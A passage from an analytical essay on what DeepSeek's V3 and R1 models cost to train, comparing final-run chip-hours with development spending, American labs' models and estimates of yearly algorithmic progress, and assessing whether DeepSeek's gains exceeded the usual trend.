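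| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hourly price of the chips is the least certain part of this calculation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that such chips cost between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At those prices, V3's run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

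Just below the total, DeepSeek says the figure excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, points out that the total also leaves out the cost of making the early version of R1 that supplied some of V3's training examples.

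Many people ignored the exclusions and treated $5.6 million as the cost of the whole project. Fortune (2025) reported that Gavin Baker, an investor, told his followers that a $6 million price tag for R1 was wildly misleading, and cited DeepSeek's own list of exclusions as proof. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the popular version of the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", according to a report quoted in the blog post *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* (2025). Both were right that the headlines were misleading, but DeepSeek had never said that it developed V3 for that sum.

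### Could DeepSeek have understated the final run?

Some people suspected that even the final run must have cost more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested this in January 2025 with the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It then compared this with what the chips could have done in the reported time. Epoch assumed the slower version of the H800, rated at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second:

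3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 23%

So the chips would have needed to run at only 23% of their rated speed, which is not suspiciously high. Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much, and attributed this to the difficulty of moving data between the model's experts on different chips.

The check depends on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. Dario Amodei, head of the rival American lab Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but noted in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens. Still, DeepSeek is unlikely to have understated its chip-hours by a large factor. If the run really took five times the reported chip-hours, then either DeepSeek trained V3 on 74 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V4-Flash in 2026, or its chips ran at about 5% of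 their rated speed. An understatement of 1.5x would be much harder to rule out.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar answer using general formulas for the cost of language models. The formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3. They predict a cost of only $2.9 million because the paper assumes a much lower price for computation.

Other labs have also reported final runs of this size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million hours on the faster H100 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025. At $2 an hour that is $4.2 million, less than V3. Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took around 6 million hours on the H200, a newer chip with more memory. (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many hours as V3.)

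### What R1 added

DeepSeek did not say what R1 had cost until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives the following figures, again at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
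| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The chip-hours are consistent with the rest of the supplement. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, and R1 on 512 chips for about 80 hours, or roughly 41,000 chip-hours.

But R1 started from a finished base model, so $294,000 covers only the last step. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds roughly $6 million for that base model. More exactly, the first two stages of V3's training and all of R1's took 2.93 million chip-hours, or $5.86 million. That total excludes research. For instance, DeepSeek mentions that it first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, but the table leaves out those trials.

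Outsiders had expected a higher cost. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for the step from V3 to R1. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued that DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost because the true figure would reveal how many chips it had. They expected creating training examples to be especially expensive. According to DeepSeek's later figures, creating them took 5,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 512 chips working for about ten hours.

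Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.4, which is fairly close given how little information it had, though this may be partly luck. Epoch assumed 8,000 training steps with 65,536 answers each, or about 524 million answers. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and in a similar run on a smaller model it used 512 answers per step. If R1-Zero used the same number, it generated only 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of what Epoch had assumed, for about a fifth of the money. In that case, the chips must have run far less efficiently than Epoch expected, which is plausible because generating long answers leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

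*Buy versus Build an LLM* notes that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, used 512 H800s for three weeks in the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, at a reported cost of $530,000. R1's figure therefore isn't out of line with what a similar lab paid for similar work.

### Estimates of everything else

Patel and Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, made the estimates of DeepSeek's resources that became the standard reply to the $5.6 million figure. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s. The rest were H20s, which are worse for training, and DeepSeek was still waiting for many of them. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total to buy and $944 million to operate.

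These sums are not the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek shares the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. One reader of *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* objected in a comment that the parent company's hardware is "completely irrelevant" to the cost of training a model, since it has so many other uses. The reader is right that the cost of all the chips should not be assigned to one model, but "completely irrelevant" goes too far, because DeepSeek could hardly have developed V3 with only the chips used in its final training run.

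The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million both cover four years of use, 50,000 chips running day and night would provide 1.75 billion chip-hours at about $1.45 each. At that rate, V3's final run of 2.788 million chip-hours would have cost about $4 million. A rental price of $2 an hour already includes a share of the hardware and electricity costs. SemiAnalysis's total is far larger mainly because it counts about 600 times as many chip-hours.

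Labs usually test ideas for a new model in thousands of small runs, and Lambert thought that V3's experiments had probably used two to four times as much compute as the final run. At DeepSeek's price, that is $11 million to $22 million. He estimated that operating the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million, most of it for chips. Lambert acknowledges in Interconnects that this estimate is rough, since he did not know whether DeepSeek owned its chips or what business costs are like in China.

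Salaries alone probably exceeded the cost of the final run. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If all 150 employees earned that much, salaries would total $15 million to $30 million a year, and senior staff presumably earn more.

Some company accounts have since become public. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports in *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) that High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and compute for its first three years, when DeepSeek took no outside money. It also reports that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan from January to July 2026. These figures imply costs of about 1.19 billion yuan (roughly $165 million), or a little under $300 million a year. DeepSeek was surely a bigger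 operation by then than in 2024, so Lambert's $500 million looks high. It isn't clearly wrong, though, because accounts spread the price of new chips over several years, and High-Flyer may still bear some of the costs.

### Comparing the wrong numbers

In most of the public argument, people compared one lab's final-run cost with another's development cost, or with something even larger. For example, a Reuters report carried by CTV News compared R1's $294,000 cost with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training its foundational models had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was referring to the cost of building a base model, which DeepSeek's figure excludes.

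| Comparison | What the DeepSeek figure counts | What the other figure counts | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million against the "billions" spent by American labs, a claim that Amodei rejects | V3's final run | Years of development at whole companies | No |
| $294,000 against more than $100 million, in CTV News | The step from V3's base model to R1 | Training a base model | No |
| $1.6 billion against $5.6 million, in a report quoted in *DeepSeek’s True Training Cost* | Servers shared with a hedge fund | V3's final run | No |
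| $5.6 million against "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Amodei | V3's final run | Training one model | Probably |
| $500 million a year against about $10 billion at American technology companies, from Interconnects | All of DeepSeek's operations | All spending on AI models | Roughly |

Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most useful one here. Anthropic trained that model nine to twelve months before he wrote, and he still considered it better than V3 at some important tasks, such as practical programming. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3. That is a big difference, but much smaller than the ratio of several hundred suggested by comparing millions with billions. Amodei does not say exactly what his figure includes, and he had an interest in the outcome as a competitor and a supporter of export controls.

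He also argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, given its reported 50,000 chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. This is less convincing, because OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. That is ten times Lambert's estimate of the cost of everything DeepSeek did in a year.

### How much goes to experiments

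DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments, but some evidence is available from MiniMax, Zhipu (a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai) and OpenAI. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their compute spending on research and development when they went public in January 2026. They did not say how much went to final training runs, so Denain and Wu estimated that part. For each released model, they converted the estimated training compute into chip-hours, assuming a plausible efficiency, and multiplied by a plausible price per chip-hour. Their figures for OpenAI come from earlier work by Epoch AI, which combined press reports of the company's total spending with similar estimates for its models.

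| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind them. Zhipu's total covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its true share may be lower. Experiments also tend to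 waste more chip time than final runs, so their share of the arithmetic performed is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

If DeepSeek resembled these companies, we can estimate the research and development compute behind V3's base and R1 from the $5.86 million that the two cost together. A share of 22.6% implies a total of about $26 million, and 9.6% implies about $61 million. Lambert's guess about V3's experiments gives a total of $17 million to $28 million, which overlaps with the lower end. Adding a year or two of salaries brings the development cost to between $30 million and $120 million. This range is rough, and it would be too low if DeepSeek experimented more than its rivals, as its many new methods might suggest. Even so, it is probably a better estimate of what the models cost than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

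### Which costs matter for market efficiency

The final-run cost reflects how much compute DeepSeek's methods need once they are known, so it is the right figure to compare with the usual yearly fall in training costs. But the claim that the research market is efficient is about improvements that are cheap to find, so testing it requires the development cost. If DeepSeek had to spend heavily to find its methods, richer labs may have been sensible not to look for them.

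A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a lab spends C a year on compute, and a research project costing R has a probability p of finding an improvement with a compute multiplier of m. If we count only the first year's savings, the project pays for itself when

p × C × (1 − 1/m) > R

OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, so a 2x multiplier would have saved it $240 million. A project costing $60 million would have been worth trying if its chance of success was above 25%. A project costing $500 million, Lambert's figure for DeepSeek's costs over a whole year, could not have paid for itself within a year even if success was certain. However, a better training method usually makes experiments cheaper too. If it halved the full $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute, the $60 million project would need only a 2.4% chance of success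 to be worth trying, and the $500 million project a 20% chance.

So a lab of OpenAI's size had good reason to search for a 2x improvement, even on a high estimate of DeepSeek's spending. The case is much weaker for small improvements. A 1.2x improvement would have saved $80 million on final runs, so the $60 million project would need a 75% chance of success to break even. The calculation assumes that the improvement works as well on the richer lab's chips as on DeepSeek's.

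Finding a method costs more than repeating it because the discoverer also pays for the ideas that fail. If a lab tests ten ideas at $2 million each and one works, the discovery has cost $20 million. Another lab that learns which idea worked can test it for $2 million. Lambert reports that his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was satisfied with its method for Tülu 3, a set of open models. A figure for the cost of the final run would include only one of them. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's compressed attention took a team several months to develop. Other labs could read about it in the V2 paper in 2024.

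It can also help just to know that something is possible, because a lab will then commit money to a project that once looked too risky. Lambert expected many teams to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, for a tenth of what OpenAI had paid. He also thought that $5.5 million would be a fair price for a model like V3 if DeepSeek had released its training data and code, since others could then skip most of the research. (Distillation can save a follower even more.)

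A lab that copies a published method still has to make it work with its own chips, data and software, and has to find out which of the many published methods are worth using. If copying removed most of this work, followers should spend a much larger share of their compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but Zhipu doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI concludes more firmly from the same two Chinese labs that they still have to pay for experiments despite learning from the leaders, and that they spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

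DeepSeek paid for the failed experiments behind its attention method and its way of balancing experts, but the $5.6 million excludes that expense. OpenAI bore part of the research expense behind R1, because it had already paid to find out that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model. It announced that model, o1, in September 2024, four months before R1 came out.

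## Were DeepSeek's gains larger than the usual yearly progress?

According to the ordinary-progress explanation, V3 was about as cheap as the usual yearly fall in costs would predict. To check this, we need an older model to compare with V3 and an estimate of how fast costs normally fall, and the answer depends heavily on both.

### Amodei's calculation

About a week after R1 came out, Amodei argued that V3 was an expected point on a familiar curve. His calculation has three steps:

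1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4x a year. By January 2025, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should therefore have cost a third or a quarter of what those models had cost.
2. V3 was worse than those models by about 2x, meaning that their makers could have matched it with half the compute. That halves the expected cost again.
3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a V3 that cost about 8x less than American models from a year earlier would be "totally normal".

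He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The 4x is a guess, as he says. He started from a 2020 paper in which his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year, and assumed that this had sped up since. He also included improvements in hardware and engineering, so the 4x is a fall in cost and not purely software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware gives about 1.3x more computation per dollar each year. Taking that out would leave about 3x for software.

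Amodei also rounded up the time between the models. Elsewhere in the essay he compares V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, costs fall 2.2x in seven months and 3.2x in ten. If V3 was also 2x worse, it should have cost about 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet, not 8 times less. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost 3.6 to 9 times less. So on Amodei's figures, V3 could have been anywhere from almost 2x behind the trend to 2x ahead of it.

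He calls "2x worse" generous to V3 but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Sonnet beat V3 by 50.8 to 42.0 at fixing real software problems and by 65.0 to 59.1 on graduate-level science questions. V3 won by 90.2 to 78.3 on MATH-500 and by 39.2 to 16.0 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Someone who mainly wanted a model for mathematics would not have considered V3 worse. Without the factor of two, V3 was between 1.1x and 4x ahead of the trend.

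Amodei also pointed out that Sonnet's price to customers was about 10x lower than the original GPT-4's, even though Sonnet was the better model and came out only 15 months later. This is weak evidence about training costs, because prices also depend on profit margins, and a lab can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. According to Tadepalli, it is partly for these reasons that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by anywhere from 9x to 900x a year.

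Amodei had commercial and political reasons to prefer this answer. The export controls that his essay defends would look less useful if a Chinese lab had made a breakthrough despite them. Outsiders also can't check the most important number, because he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. But he does explain why V3 surprised people who knew the trend. When a leading lab finds a way to halve the compute needed to train a model, it usually spends the same money or more on a better one, so its total spending doesn't fall even though the cost of reaching a given quality does.

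This kind of calculation works less well for R1 because labs had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on this scale to teach reasoning, and no yearly trend had been established. Amodei thought that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage still brought huge gains, and that several companies could therefore make good reasoning models for a while. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a 10x efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had shown this gain first, with o1.

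### A comparison with Llama

Meta published much more about its costs than Anthropic did. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 11.5

Llama's training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11.1 times the 2.788 million hours V3 took on H800s. By the six-operations rule, each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second in both runs. V3 therefore took fewer chip-hours almost entirely because its training needed less arithmetic.

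If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by g^(5/12) in five months. This is what different rates predict:

| Software progress a year | Expected saving in five months | Part of the 11.5x left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.6x | 7.3x |
| 4x | 1.8x | 6.5x |
| 10x | 2.6x | 4.4x |

Progress would have to run at about 350x a year to explain the whole difference.

V3 also scored higher than Llama on most tests. Its base version beat Llama's by 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval, a coding test. Llama did better on a reading test based on school exams, 56.8 to 51.3. The saving at equal quality might therefore be larger than 11.5x for mathematics and code, and smaller for some kinds of reading.

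Five months may understate the gap, because a lab chooses its methods well before it releases a model. Meta's training text stopped at the end of 2023. If Meta chose its methods a year before DeepSeek did, progress of 4x a year would leave a 2.9x gain unexplained, and progress of 10x a year would explain nearly all of the gain.

### Meta was a slow runner to race against

Meta deliberately used an older design for Llama, choosing a dense model over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. It wrote that the architecture had barely changed from the first two versions, and credited the improvement mainly to better data and more compute. Comparing DeepSeek's model with Llama therefore counts several years of work on mixtures of experts as if it had all happened between July and December.

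OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of its training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, used 6.4 times less. If efficiency improved 3x a year, the saving over that time would be 6.8x, close to what DeepSeek achieved. But V3 was clearly the better model. In DeepSeek's test of open-ended conversation, where another AI model judged the answers, V3 won about 86% of comparisons with the original GPT-4. Its saving at equal quality must therefore have been larger than 6.4x, so V3 could have been ahead of a 3x trend.

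Llama came out 16 months after GPT-4 and used 1.8 times as much compute. With efficiency improving 3x a year, it should have been as good as a GPT-4 trained on almost eight times the original compute. Meta described Llama's quality as comparable to GPT-4's. If the two models were equal, Llama was nearly 8x behind the trend, which would explain the whole gap that remains between Llama and V3 after allowing for 3x yearly progress. Llama was probably better than the original GPT-4, so its shortfall was smaller than 8x.

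The next table lists the three comparisons. The row for Sonnet is based on cost instead of compute, and on Amodei's view that V3 was 2x worse.

| Older model | Months before V3 | V3's saving at equal quality | Expected at 3x a year | Expected at 4x | Expected at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | more than 6.4x | 6.8x | 11x | 56x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 to 10 | 1.8x to 4.5x | 1.9x to 2.5x | 2.2x to 3.2x | 3.8x to 6.8x |
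| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | about 11.5x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.6x |

V3 looks extraordinary compared with Llama but fairly normal compared with Sonnet, so people could calculate correctly and still disagree about whether DeepSeek had made a breakthrough or was on trend. Sonnet is the better comparison for judging whether DeepSeek had overtaken the best American methods, but its cost is also the least certain number here.

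### How fast is the usual progress?

Estimates of the normal rate differ almost as much as these comparisons. The figure of 3x a year comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. A later calculation with updated data widened this range to between 1.5x and 64x.

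The study fitted a formula to each model's prediction error. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) reduces it to a simple version that considers only the amount of training data:

ln L = constant − β ln D − γt

L is the error, D is the amount of training data, and t is the time in years. β measures how much extra data helps, and γ measures how much the error falls each year for the same amount of data. The yearly rate of progress is γ/β. For example, if γ and β are both 0.4, a year of progress lowers the error as much as multiplying the data by e, or about 2.7.

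This formula assumes that every lab in a given year uses the same methods, but some labs have better methods than others, and a lab's methods affect how much data and compute it chooses to use. Whitfill gives the example of a lab whose methods are good enough to beat its rivals with a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to use more. If such labs are common, models trained on little data will perform surprisingly well, and the formula will underestimate the value of data and overestimate yearly progress. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, both errors are reversed.

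V3 and Llama are an example of the first case, since the lab with less compute had the more efficient design. With a formula that omits the difference between Meta and DeepSeek, the whole 11.5x would count as five months of progress.

Whitfill simulated how large the error could be, using the amounts of data and dates from the original study and setting true progress at 45% a year. The formula's estimate was only 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He also noticed that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the original study had found about 0.04. If that gap is entirely due to this bias, the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and true progress was closer to 1.1x a year than 2.7x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The original study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its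 data.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. Even so, his best guess was about 10x a year, much higher than his earlier result, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The estimate covers all training compute, including reinforcement learning and other training done after a model has learned to predict text. He warned that his guess could change from day to day.

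Many of the newer estimates come from choosing a level of capability and tracking the least compute needed to reach it over time. This avoids some of the assumptions in the older formula, but it can produce absurd results when models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the efficiency gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. The comparison between Llama and V3 has a milder version of the same problem.

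MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this approach and weights some capability levels more heavily than others. The median across levels is lower, at 16× per year. These estimates of catch-up progress can include models distilled from stronger ones, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. DeepSeek could therefore be on such a trend because it was catching up to stronger models.

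*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the quality of each model's software from its capability and training compute. Among the models with the best software at any given time, software improved about 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. This was considerably faster than among the most capable models. V3 was remarkable for how much it did with little compute, so it makes sense to judge it by the faster rate.

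The rate of progress also depends on the test. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a review of such estimates, puts progress at roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year on general text prediction and knowledge tests, but above 10x on mathematics and coding. V3's biggest leads over Llama were in mathematics and code, where models have been improving fastest.

Ho's review also compares two models directly, without a complicated statistical model. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU. Based on how scores rise with compute, the review estimates progress of 2x to 5x a year. Both models come from one company and were released several years apart, which strengthens the comparison, but it relies on a single test that later labs had plenty of time to prepare for.

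Another reason to doubt the highest estimates is the total gain they imply. GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho found this hard to believe, given how similar the two designs are. He thought much of the gain came from better training data, along with a few changes that help more as models grow. Most recently, Tadepalli combined four estimates and got about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x, but half the weight goes to a study of inference, so the result doesn't measure training alone.

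### How big an overlooked gain could there be?

Across Ho's 80% interval, five months of progress would reduce the compute needed by 1.3x to 5.1x. Even a 5.1x reduction would leave a 2.3x gap between Llama and V3. Ordinary progress is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference, unless Meta settled on its methods long before Llama's release.

With Sonnet as the comparison, the same interval implies a saving of 1.5x to 26x over 7 to 10 months. V3's estimated saving of 1.8x to 4.5x falls inside that range. The assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek are that Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was just as good, only seven months separated them, and progress was just 2x a year. Under those assumptions, V3 would be 6x ahead of the trend. So if Amodei's account of Sonnet's cost is roughly right, DeepSeek was not ten times ahead of the usual progress at the American frontier.

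The uncertainty in these estimates could easily hide a smaller gain. We can't tell from them whether DeepSeek was 2x ahead of Anthropic or was 2x behind and made up the difference by learning from others. Even if DeepSeek had found a 2x improvement that Anthropic had missed, that would fit Christiano's picture of normal research.

The gap with Llama is easier to investigate because Meta explained its choice. Meta knew about mixture-of-experts models but chose a design that needed more compute, to keep training stable. DeepSeek then trained a mixture-of-experts model without a single restart, which suggests that Meta may have used a lot of extra compute to avoid a manageable risk.

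## Had better-funded labs missed these methods?

Meta deliberately chose a more expensive design for Llama, so Llama isn't an example of a well-funded lab missing a method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are harder to judge because they publish little about how they train their models. The evidence about them is a few disclosures from before V3, some later remarks by employees, and statistical comparisons of many labs' models.

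### What the closed labs already had

Mixture of experts saved V3 more arithmetic than any other method, and Google was using it before V3 came out. Google's early 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, but reports in 2023 described it as a mixture of experts with around 1.8 trillion parameters. If those reports were right, OpenAI released such a model 21 months before V3. We don't know whether Google or OpenAI had DeepSeek's refinements, such as very small experts and the adjustable bias that balances the load among them.

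The best evidence on the key-value cache and 8-bit training comes from a smaller company, the chatbot service Character.AI. Noam Shazeer, one of its founders, had proposed shared keys and values while at Google. In June 2024, six months before V3, the company described how it had cut its costs. Its models combined Shazeer's method with attention that often covered only recent text, and some layers reused other layers' cache. Together these changes shrank the cache more than 20-fold. According to AI News, Character.AI also trained its models with 8-bit integers from the start and had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022. V3's 8-bit training was apparently new among large open-weight models, but at least one closed lab was already training in a different 8-bit format.

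The factor of 33 is the company's own figure, and it may include cheaper chips as well as better methods. The cache design is easier to check. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* tested a closely related design and found that it saved a lot of memory and sped up inference without making the model worse on short or long texts.

But a lab may know about a method and choose not to use it. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that Character.AI adopted shared keys and values despite their drawbacks because they did not hurt user engagement much. A lab that sells a programming assistant might have tested the same method and rejected it. Google almost certainly knew about Character.AI's methods by the time V3 came out, because it had licensed the company's research and hired 32 of its researchers, including everyone who worked on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict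 text). Character.AI then stopped developing its own models and, according to Sacra, switched to open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others.

OpenAI was clearly first to reasoning models, with o1. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2025 podcast that the company could have retrained its earlier Claude Sonnet model for about the price DeepSeek had advertised. He thought DeepSeek had waited and then benefited from efficiency gains that everyone else was seeing too.

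Chen's remark is fairly credible because the product it refers to already existed and Chen was giving a competitor credit for independent work. However, it covers only "some" of the ideas, and o1's existence doesn't show that OpenAI had trained it as cheaply as DeepSeek trained R1. Bricken's claim is much harder to check because it is about a training run that Anthropic had no reason to carry out. It matches Amodei's account, but Amodei runs the company Bricken works for, so we shouldn't treat the two accounts as independent. Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer, and their claims would be easier to believe if Anthropic had named the methods it used.

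### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for differences between labs' methods in the results. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, each with an estimate of its training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, and fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

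Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term measures progress that all labs share. The developer term measures how much better one company's models do than others with the same compute and date. The remainder is particular to one model. Because each major developer has its own term, the formula avoids part of the error that Whitfill found in earlier estimates.

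Dividing an effect by β turns it into a compute multiplier:

multiplier = 10^(effect / β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 and β is 0.789, which gives a multiplier of about 2.3. In other words, a typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model. The main results are:

| What differs | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Shared progress from early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5x |
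| Efficiency of different developers | up to 61x |
| Efficiency of one developer's own models, 90th percentile against 10th | 41x |
| Training compute of the top-scoring model, first period to last | about 5,000x |

The last row explains the paper's best-known finding, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. Better methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold.

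Shared progress of 7.5x in about 21 months is roughly 3x a year, in line with the older estimates. But the fitted effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so all of the measured progress occurred by mid-2024. It seems unlikely that progress really stopped just before V3.

The wide spread between developers is hard to reconcile with an efficient research market. A lab that could get the same score with a sixtieth of the compute has a strong incentive to hire its rival's staff, read its papers and run experiments until the gap closes. The 41x spread within companies is even harder to reconcile, because a company already knows its own methods. Mertens and colleagues suggest that this spread may leave a lot of room for further gains.

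Some of this spread probably comes from how the researchers counted compute. Microsoft's multiplier is 60.5x, and its small Phi models learned largely from text other models had written. Epoch AI cites Phi as an example of how such synthetic data can reduce training compute, though the usual count leaves out the compute the larger model used to write the text. Distillation lowers the count in the same way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. The most efficient model in the 15% comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model Nvidia had already trained.

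Some developers may also have aimed their training at particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems, the spread within companies rose from 41x to 186x. A company that releases one model for mathematics and another for conversation would show a large gap on such a test even if it trained both equally well.

### Why DeepSeek looks ordinary in this comparison

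DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3x is the lowest of the ten major developers and is not statistically distinguishable from 1x. The same conversion gives Meta 4.8x and OpenAI about 10x. These figures imply that Meta was twice as efficient as DeepSeek, which is hard to believe because DeepSeek's V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

The main problem is that Mertens and colleagues' formula for compute multiplies training tokens by all of a model's parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. They put V3 at about 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, whereas its 37 billion active parameters imply about 10²⁴·⁵. They therefore overstated V3's compute 18-fold and understated its efficiency by the same factor. Correcting this would raise DeepSeek's multiplier by less than 18-fold, because the multiplier is an average that includes dense models.

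The error also affects the finding about the frontier. GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's guess, so the researchers repeated their analysis without such guesses, which made V3 the top model of the last period. By their figures, extra compute explains about four fifths of the improvement in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3. If V3's compute is calculated from its active parameters, with the same β, it explains only about a quarter. V3 used roughly four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 73.2%, compared with 30.2% for Llama.

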